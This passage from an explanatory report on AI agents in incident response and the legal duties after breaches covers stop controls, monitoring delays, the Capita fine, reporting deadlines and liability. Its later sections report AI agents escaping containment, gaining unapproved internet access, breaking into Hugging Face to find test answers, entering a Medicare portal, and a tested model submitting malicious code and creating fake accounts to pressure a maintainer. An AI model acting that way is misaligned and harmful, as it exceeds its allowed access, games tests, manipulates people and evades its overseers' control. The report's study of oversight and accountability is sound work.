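Neither case involved an AI agent. Public accounts of an agent isolating a healthy system by mistake are hard to find, especially ones that include how long it took to restore the system. Mohsin and colleagues mention only in passing that analysts reversed some of CyberAlly's unintended blocks. But an agent's mistakes could be slow to undo for the same reasons McAfee's and Microsoft's were. A machine may be unable to receive the repair, or the action may have destroyed something.

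Analysts can't reverse an action by AI until they know that AI took it, and in the incident that Enriquez observed, they didn't know. An exercise at the distributor should therefore measure the time from when AI isolates a healthy server to when orders are moving again. It should also test recovery when AI isolates many machines, because reconnecting one laptop by hand in ten minutes is tolerable, but reconnecting 400 that way would take about 67 hours of work.

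Few companies practise this. SC Media UK's *How AI Changes Incident Response* reports that 71% of organisations in ISACA's 2026 survey had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident, and only 3% had mature written procedures. AI-related incidents include attacks that use AI, such as faked voices, so even fewer organisations may have rehearsed stopping their own AI.

### Stopping the AI

A reviewer can refuse one request while the agent continues with others, so someone also needs the power to stop the agent altogether. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should be able to pause or shut down a model at any point in a task. His reason is that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code, as engineers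 can with traditional software. He would treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker, and would keep the controls outside the model.

The distributor must therefore be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. The night analyst should be able to disable the account the agent uses, through a system the agent has no permission to change.

OpenAI has built a stop of this kind for its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The models also stop if the system itself fails. At 1,500 commands an hour, the rate Meyers gave for attacking agents, an agent could still issue about 15 commands in 35 seconds. That could mean 15 locked accounts, so even with a fast stop, AI still needs a limit on how many accounts it may lock.

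The 35 seconds also begin only when someone decides to intervene. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish whether a top-priority alert was false. At those speeds, nearly all the delay would come before the decision to intervene.

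A stop can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes a September 2026 incident in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for about two and a half more hours before someone stopped it manually. Whoever orders a stop should therefore check that the agent has stopped acting, and the log should record the times of the order and the agent's last action.

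OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within the 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible for research because a needless pause mainly delays OpenAI's own work. Stopping a defensive agent during an attack is riskier. If the agent is stopped after isolating the clerk's laptop but before locking the clerk's account, the intruder can keep using the stolen password. The distributor's stop control should leave existing isolations in place, prevent new actions and alert an analyst who can continue by hand. Undoing the agent's work would then be a separate decision.

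### If people cannot approve every step

Some security specialists think that human approval will fail however well a company designs it, because there will be too many requests. TechTarget reports that companies are expected to run thousands of agents. Mohsin and colleagues cite a figure of 4,484 alerts a day. Reviewing that many at two minutes each would take about 150 hours, so a company would need 19 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

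OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough to show what the whole series is leading to, now that a model may work on a task for hours or days. This argument would hold even with unlimited staff. Suppose that an agent investigating phishing at the distributor asks to read the clerk's mailbox, then to search everyone's mailboxes, and later to send the results to an outside service for analysis. Analysts on three different shifts might reasonably approve one request each, even though nobody would have approved sending the whole company's email to an outsider.

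OpenAI's approach is to monitor the whole run, pausing it to consult the user when something looks wrong. Nadella's principles would add limits on what a model can access, tamper-proof records that people can read, and audits that do not depend on the model under review. Combined with pre-authorisation, these measures would leave people to set limits, handle exceptions and examine results.

A monitor that can pause a run and refer it to a person works well for long sequences of small actions, but it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. The monitor can also miss problems, or detect them only after the agent has done something irreversible. When it pauses a run, the person asked to decide needs the same time, evidence and authority as any other approver, though they should have fewer requests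 to consider.

The argument from numbers is much weaker for actions that are rare and far-reaching. The distributor's CISO might receive ten requests a year to isolate a server, few enough to consider each one properly. They would give her little practice, though, so the company should include some mistaken requests in its exercises and see whether she refuses them.

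## After a breach: legal duties and penalties

In March 2023 the British outsourcing company Capita usually had one analyst on each SOC shift. Its EDR software could stop a suspicious program, but only a person could isolate a computer. When the software reported malicious activity on an employee's laptop, the SOC took 58 hours to isolate the laptop. The attacker went on to steal data on about 6.7 million people, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita £14 million.

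### Capita's 58 hours

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs the attack in detail.

| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 7.52 | The laptop downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 8.00 | The EDR software sends the SOC a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 8.50 | A second automatic alert flags the missed response target |
| 22 March, 12.21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator's account, which gives wide control of the network |
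| 24 March, 18.07 | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| 29 March, 17.26 | The attacker starts copying data, eventually taking almost a terabyte |
| 31 March, 0.22 to 6.07 | The attacker installs ransomware and resets passwords, affecting 59,359 accounts |
| 31 March, 18.30 | Capita reports the breach to the ICO |

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. An analyst who met that target would have isolated the laptop more than three hours before the attacker obtained the administrator's account. By the time the SOC acted, the attacker no longer needed the laptop. The ICO found that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even within four, would more likely than not have confined the attack to one machine.

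Capita replied that its EDR software had stopped the malicious file immediately and that the SOC had raised a ticket to have the laptop removed from the network. The ICO pointed out that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned this automatic step. The file had still run long enough to download two more hacking tools.

Capita also said that its SOC had been unusually busy, and alerts that month were in fact double the recent average for high-priority ones. But the SOC had answered fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts on time in every month since November, and it did worse in December and January, when there were fewer of them. Senior managers knew about the problem. They had received a request for more money in September 2022 and approved it in January, two months before the attack.

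### From an internal target to a legal standard

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), Britain's version of the EU's data protection law, requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. It sets no time limit for responding to an alert. To decide what was appropriate, the ICO compared Capita's target with those of 16 other SOC services. Their targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged about 68 minutes, so Capita's one-hour target was reasonable, but its performance against that target was not.

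Capita objected that the target was its own and that no law or contract required it to respond within an hour. It had set the target high to encourage improvement, and it argued that the ICO had exceeded its powers by commenting on the target. The ICO answered that it has to judge whether a company's measures are adequate and whether the company carries them out, which includes looking at internal targets and common industry practice.

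Capita's objection deserves some sympathy, because companies will set easier targets if regulators treat every ambitious one as a promise. But the ICO did not rely on the target alone. Even the slowest of the 16 services aimed to respond within four hours, and Capita took more than 14 times as long, so it would probably have lost the argument had it set no target. A company that aimed to respond within 15 minutes and took 50 would have a much better case.

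An hour may not remain fast enough either. The ICO treated CrowdStrike's 2017 average breakout time as current, although intruders have since become much faster. The UK GDPR requires companies to take account of the state of the art, so a regulator could reasonably expect faster containment as attacks speed up and the tools for stopping them improve.

The size of the fine is a poor guide to what a slow response costs. In April 2025 the ICO proposed penalties of £45 million. In its final calculation it arrived at £58.1 million before considering whether the total was proportionate. It then cut this by 65%, to £20.3 million, partly because it was fining two companies in the same group over the same facts and partly because of Capita's finances and admission of liability. A settlement reduced the total to £14 million.

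That sum also covers weak controls that helped the attacker reach the administrator's account, a failing the ICO dates to 2018. The ICO did not divide the sum between the two failings in its notice. Capita agreed not to appeal, so no court has tested the ICO's reasoning.

The parent company paid £8 million of the fine, and its pensions subsidiary paid £6 million. The subsidiary was a processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of others, in this case more than 600 pension schemes. The contractor that watches the dental distributor's network at night could be in a similar position if it handles personal data for the distributor. The distributor would still have its own duty to keep that data secure.

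### Whether the law now requires automation

The Capita case is good evidence that a company can break the law by leaving containment to too few people, or to people who respond too slowly. It also comes close to requiring some automation from large companies. The ICO criticised Capita for checking and responding to alerts manually. It thought the EDR software should have raised the alert to the highest priority once it recognised the attacker's tools, and it treated the software's failure to do so as Capita's own breach. It added that "additional automation" might be expected of a company that sells SOC services.

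None of this amounts to a duty to use AI. A fixed rule can raise an alert's priority when it detects a known hacking tool, and according to the product's data sheet, analysts could quarantine a machine with a single click. Capita could also have hired more analysts. The ICO considered three per shift typical for a company of its size, and Capita more than doubled its analysts after the attack. A vendor who cites the case as a legal reason to buy an AI agent is therefore claiming too much. The ICO wanted a timely response and would have had little reason to care whether a person, a rule or a model provided it.

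### Deadlines for reporting a breach

A company that has contained an attack may still have to report it under several sets of rules. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that holds personal data. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, while the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Companies listed in the US have a separate duty to inform investors under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules.

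| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | What the organisation must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible, with reasons for any delay | Whether the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, in which case it need not report |
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | Whether the incident is significant |
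| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | First notice within 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of that notice; final report a month after the update | Whether the incident meets the criteria for a major one |
| SEC rule | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days | Whether a reasonable investor would consider it important |

The GDPR assigns the decision to the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data is used. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If the breach is likely to create a high risk for individuals, the controller must normally tell them too.

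It can be hard to identify when the 72-hour period starts. Suppose the distributor's investigators discover the copied payroll file at 11.00 on Monday. Counting from then, the company has until 11.00 on Thursday to notify the ICO. But the CISO had known since 2.50 on Saturday morning that an intruder was using a stolen password on the delivery server. If that knowledge made the company aware of a breach, the deadline is 2.50 on Tuesday morning. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may carry out a short investigation first. The distributor would be wise to work to the Tuesday deadline, because the law lets it send what it knows and add details later.

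AI makes it harder to say when a company became aware of a breach. If an agent concludes on Saturday that someone has stolen the payroll file, and nobody reads its report until Monday, it is unclear whether the company has been aware since Saturday. The Capita case does not settle this, because the ICO fined Capita for poor security rather than late notification, although the first alert came nine days before Capita reported the breach. A company that left reports unread to delay the start of the 72 hours would still repeat the failing for which the ICO fined Capita.

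In the United States, the deadline for disclosing an incident runs from the day the company decides it is material. A company that decides on a Friday has until the following Thursday to file a public notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. To keep companies from putting off the decision, the SEC requires them to make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the notice must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if immediate disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

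A company that has not yet decided whether an incident is material can disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01. If it later decides that the incident is material, it has four business days from that decision to file under Item 1.05, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. Early notices are often incomplete. *Cybersecurity Incidents* reports that River Financial Corp filed one on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times in the next five weeks.

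### Proposed changes

The EU may soon extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96 under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments to several digital laws. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* notes that organisations would also have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a single entry point through which a company could meet its reporting duties under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA without sending separate reports for each.

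These changes were still proposals at the start of December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) set out the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and the Council still has to agree a final text with the Parliament. In early November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that no right or obligation had changed. Companies therefore cannot yet rely on the proposed 96-hour limit. Even if the proposal passes, it will not amend the UK GDPR.

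The case for a higher threshold is that regulators receive many reports of minor breaches. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. The drawback is that regulators would hear less about breaches where a company had convinced itself that the risk was low. One mistaken assessment could then keep a breach from both the regulator and the people affected.

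American companies also want changes. A joint petition asks the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects the responses. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a group of financial trade associations asks the SEC to extend any changes to the parallel rules for foreign companies listed in the US.

### What AI can prepare and what people sign

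AI is well suited to much of the work of notification. It can assemble a timeline from login records, search stolen files for names and account numbers, draft the notice in the form each regulator requires, and track the different deadlines.

This help would be welcome in counting the people affected. In January 2024 Capita told the ICO that the attack had affected about 1.1 million people whose data it controlled and 2.9 million whose data it processed for others. Eight months later it lowered the first figure to about 632,000, because the count had included duplicates, and raised the second to about 6 million, because the count had left out an analysis of its pension services. Its outside experts needed seven months and up to 147 full-time workers to sort through the data. AI could probably have shortened that work, but it could also have repeated both mistakes, and someone would still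 have had to check which systems the search covered.

Deciding how much danger the stolen data creates is a separate task. Capita treated a person as high-risk if the stolen data included their name and at least one item from a list, such as a passport number, health information, or bank details with an address. It found about 9,400 such people among those whose data it controlled. Software could apply that list to millions of records, but the important judgement was choosing what to put on it.

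Suppose the distributor's payroll file, which contains names and bank details, has no addresses. Under Capita's list, the 900 employees would not be classified as high-risk. But an intruder who knows where they work and bank could send them a convincing message about their next pay packet. A person who noticed this might tell the employees anyway. The distributor can let AI apply such a list as long as a named person approves the list and considers what it leaves out in each case.

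Materiality is even harder to reduce to a list, because the SEC expects companies to consider factors such as reputation and customer relationships as well as money. An AI tool could calculate that a morning without deliveries cost £40,000, but whether investors would care depends on, for instance, whether the distributor's largest customer was already thinking of leaving. The finance director and the lawyers may know that, but it may not be in any file the AI can read.

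Whoever signs a notice should check its facts against the original records. In Britain, a person commits an offence if they knowingly or recklessly make a materially false statement in response to an information notice from the ICO. A lawyer who sent an AI's draft without reading it would be taking both a personal and a professional risk.

### When directors and officers are personally exposed

The ICO fined two companies in the Capita group, not the analyst on shift or the managers who had understaffed the SOC. Other laws hold individuals responsible, in different ways.

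NIS2 requires the management body, usually the board, to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Those measures include incident handling, so the board should probably understand any decision to let AI isolate critical systems. Directors can be liable if the organisation breaches these requirements. For the most important organisations, national authorities can also seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who has still not corrected serious problems after other measures have failed. The details depend on each country's law.

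DORA gives the management body of a financial firm "ultimate responsibility" for managing its technology risk. It also requires countries to let their regulators penalise members of that body, subject to conditions in national law. Under both laws, a board can delegate the work but remains answerable for overseeing it.

The best-known criminal case involves Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a serious crime. The Record's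 *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he received three years' probation.

Sullivan's lawyers argued in an application to the US Supreme Court (2026) that he had been prosecuted for protecting drivers' data from public exposure. The Court declined to review the conviction in June 2026, as MLex reported in *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026). His lawyers may be right that paying the hackers helped contain the damage, but the jury convicted him for concealing the breach. A security officer who contains an attack badly but reports it honestly is in a much safer legal position than Sullivan was.

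The SEC's case against Timothy Brown tested whether security officers could also be liable for what their companies tell investors. Brown led security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product attackers had used to reach its customers in 2020. The SEC sued him and the company in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about known weaknesses. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* describes the case as a departure from earlier ones, which had focused largely on negligence and companies' disclosure procedures.

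The SEC also argued that poor cybersecurity could itself breach the rules on internal accounting controls. That would have moved the law from punishing false statements towards punishing weak security. The judge rejected this argument and dismissed many of the other charges, but allowed a claim about the company's public description of its security to proceed. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion and does not concede that the case was wrong. As a result, no court decided whether Brown was liable on the remaining claim, and the SEC could bring a similar case against someone else.

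Many security officers feared that the SolarWinds case would lead to their own candid reports being used as evidence against them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes the worry that they would stop documenting weaknesses. The Capita case suggests that a lack of records would do little to protect the company. Capita's security tests had identified the weak controls before the attack, and the ICO took this as a sign that Capita had accepted the risk. But the ICO also said that managers who did not know about the SOC's poor performance ought to have known.

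The FTC's case against Drizly, an American alcohol delivery company, came closer to holding an individual responsible for weak security. In 2020 a hacker stole data about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had learned of security problems two years before the breach and failed to fix them, and that Drizly had misled customers about its safeguards. The FTC criticised Rellas in particular for not putting a senior executive in charge of security.

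The FTC's final order, issued in January 2023, applies to Rellas personally. If he runs another business that collects data about more than 25,000 people, or becomes a senior officer responsible for its security, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected that the FTC was substituting its own judgement about a company's priorities for the chief executive's. The order was a settlement and imposed no fine, so it is weak evidence of what a court would do. It also concerned years of neglect. If the distributor's CISO lost the payroll file by hesitating for ten minutes at 2.40 on a Saturday, Drizly and the other two cases would give little reason to expect a personal penalty.

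### "The AI decided" as a defence

Suppose an AI agent classifies the alert on the clerk's laptop as harmless and closes it, and the intruder steals the payroll file. The distributor tells the ICO that the AI made the decision.

Blaming the AI is unlikely to work as a defence, because the company has the duty to keep data secure and chose the AI as one means of doing so. Capita's EDR software made a comparable mistake when it failed to raise the alert's priority, and the ICO held Capita responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website. The case involved a small sum and binds no other court, but its reasoning would apply just as easily to a security agent.

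California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

A company has a defence if it took proper care. Two December 2023 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help show how this might work. In a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court held that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's safeguards were inadequate, but that the organisation must prove they were appropriate. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, it held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but do not have to show that its managers committed the infringement or knew about it.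 British courts may consider both rulings but are not bound by them.

The same mistake by an AI agent could therefore have different consequences for different companies. If a company tested the agent on its own alerts, had people check a sample of those the agent closed and limited what the agent could decide alone, it can argue that it took appropriate measures and suffered an error that no reasonable system would have prevented. Its entries in the Security Autonomy Matrix, including the limits, the residual risk and the evidence for each renewal, would help it make that case. A company that left a vendor's default settings in place and never looked at them would have little to argue except that the AI made the decision.

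An officer has a better chance of using the AI's actions as a defence when the offence requires knowledge. Someone who never learned of a breach because an agent closed the alert cannot have set out to conceal it. This gives executives an incentive to know less, which rules such as NIS2 and DORA partly counter by requiring directors to oversee security. The defence also fails once the officer learns the truth. A CISO who signs an AI-drafted notice saying that no data was taken, knowing that some was, is responsible for the false statement.

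The distributor might try to recover its losses from the AI's vendor. Whether it can depends largely on the contract, which may cap the vendor's liability well below the cost of a breach. Agents that themselves break into systems or leak data raise further questions about who caused the harm.

### When containment itself breaks a duty

Telling AI to disconnect everything at the first sign of trouble does not make a company legally safe. Under the UK GDPR, security includes the "availability and resilience" of systems as well as the confidentiality of data, and organisations should be able to restore access promptly after an incident. In the Capita case, the ICO counted the temporary loss of access to data among the harms, although ransomware caused that loss, not a deliberate disconnection.

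EDPB guidance treats even a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible breach that an organisation should record, although planned maintenance does not count. Whether the organisation has to report a breach depends on the risk to people. A hospital that cannot reach patients' records may have to cancel operations, so it would probably have to notify the regulator. A media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours probably would not.

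Deliberate and proportionate isolation of a system looks more like maintenance than a security failure. But if an AI agent isolates the hospital's records system by mistake, that looks more like an accident, and the law might treat it as a reportable breach even though no attacker was involved. Mistaken isolation might also be reportable under the laws on essential services. NIS2's definition of a significant incident includes severe disruption to an organisation's services, and DORA covers unplanned events that harm the availability of a financial firm's services. A bank whose agent mistakenly locked every customer out for a day might have to report its own security tool's action as a major incident.

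It is hard to find public examples of a regulator penalising an organisation for containing an attack too aggressively. One likely reason is that the duty is to take appropriate measures, which leaves room for difficult decisions made with incomplete information. The distributor could defend isolating the delivery server by showing that it weighed the missed deliveries against the likely theft and had a way to restore service. It would struggle to defend isolating the payroll system on payday over a low-confidence alert, with nobody available to reconnect it.

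Customers may also have claims. Some of the 2,000 dental practices might have contracts that require delivery by a certain day, and a cyberattack excuses late delivery only if the contract or the general law allows it. If the alert was a false positive, the distributor can't use that excuse, because there was no cyberattack. The distributor's lawyers should read those contracts before the CISO pre-authorises AI to isolate the server, because a promise of next-day delivery raises the cost of every mistaken isolation.

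## When an AI system causes the breach

The Capita case involved a criminal attacker, a company that responded too slowly and a regulator that fined it. Responsibility is harder to divide when an AI system is the intruder, when an attacker takes over the victim's AI, or when a defensive AI cuts off a healthy machine.

Up to five parties may share the loss. The operator runs the AI and chooses its task, tools and access. The developer trains the underlying model and decides which safeguards come with it. A security supplier may build that model into a product and run it for customers. The victim suffers the break-in or outage, and an insurer may have to pay for part of the loss. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into another company.

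### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had found the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know whose AI had carried it out.

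Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access in the test, but they obtained it and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

The table combines Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's technical report.

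| Date in 2026 | Event | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get unapproved internet access | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | Monitoring flags suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared server | Staff take the server offline; testing resumes on 7 July |
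| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack that week |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
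| 20 July | Evidence links the two incidents | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help. But it could only block the agents from its own systems, and they kept attacking OpenAI's systems until 19 July. Only OpenAI, as the operator, could stop the agents, and it did not yet know that it needed to.

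According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Other developers' safeguards made the investigation harder. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. The agents it was investigating had no such filters. Hugging Face switched to a model it could download and run on its own computers.

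OpenAI seems to have missed its best chance on 27 June, when it could have stopped the test. Stopping would have caused some delay, so even a small risk of a serious breakout would have justified it. The staff on call already knew that agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware of this message board or its significance.

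OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. This makes it hard to call the incident a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted which flaws the agents would find, but staff had seen agents get around similar restrictions weeks earlier.

### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

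The complaint and OpenAI's published account both describe warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, but they differ on who noticed the loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and that it told Hugging Face the next day. In both versions, Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it.

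The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had allegedly disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also hurt the company, because a danger every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

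California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, but they would be far larger if it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Those orders could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

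Other states may follow. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the same incident in August.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task, not a hacking test. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files.

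OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government may have caused some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

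The case shows a weakness in breach-reporting laws. They mostly put the duty to report on whoever holds the data, but an agency cannot report an intrusion it does not know about. The organisation whose AI broke in may know more but often has no duty to tell the victim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But most of the law's definition of such incidents concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

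*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply to such incidents. The criminal law is hard to apply because the main offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A researcher who only asked an AI model a question about health statistics probably did neither. The privacy law protects personal information, so it may not apply if the model read only statistics.

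### A test with two responsible parties

OpenAI was both operator and developer in these two cases. In a third, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the developer was the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

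The test ran with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. Disconnecting the test from the internet would have protected the project whatever the model was inclined to do, and the operator was best placed to do so. But Anthropic had trained the model, and in its own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Clearer instructions from the institute might therefore have made little difference, so the developer bears more of the responsibility than it would if the model had simply misunderstood its task.

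A contract could settle in advance how two such organisations divide the cost of an accident. It would not bind the software project's maintainer, who could bring a claim against either organisation.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, and by mid-November it said the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen money. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI.

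The thieves are responsible for the crime but are unlikely to compensate anyone. If Segal is right about the tool, Binance was its operator as well as the victim and has no outside supplier to blame. A customer or regulator would ask whether Binance took proper care in limiting what the tool could do and who could instruct it. The same questions would arise if the thieves had hijacked an employee's account, so the case is closer to Capita's than to OpenAI's.

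### Legal routes and their limits

Anyone seeking compensation or a penalty has to show that these events fall under laws written mainly for human wrongdoers. The details vary by country, but the main legal routes are similar.

| Route | Who usually brings the claim | What they must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The person or business harmed | A duty of care, a failure to take that care, and foreseeable loss as a result | Courts often reject claims between strangers for purely financial loss |
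| Computer misuse laws | Prosecutors, and in some places the computer's owner | Unauthorised access, usually with intent or knowledge | Perhaps no person knew about the access |
| Data security laws | A regulator, and sometimes the people affected | Inadequate protection of personal data | The intruder may have taken no personal data |
| Unfair business practices and public nuisance | A state or other public authority | Unlawful or misleading conduct, or unreasonable interference with a public right | Courts have little experience of treating AI testing as a nuisance |
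| Product liability | An injured person | A defective product that caused injury or damaged property | Software may not count as a product |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A broken promise and a loss that followed | The contract may cap the loss or exclude it |

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach has already raised the question of what OpenAI knew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes the access. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. It may also dispute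 the nonprofit's right to sue, since the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

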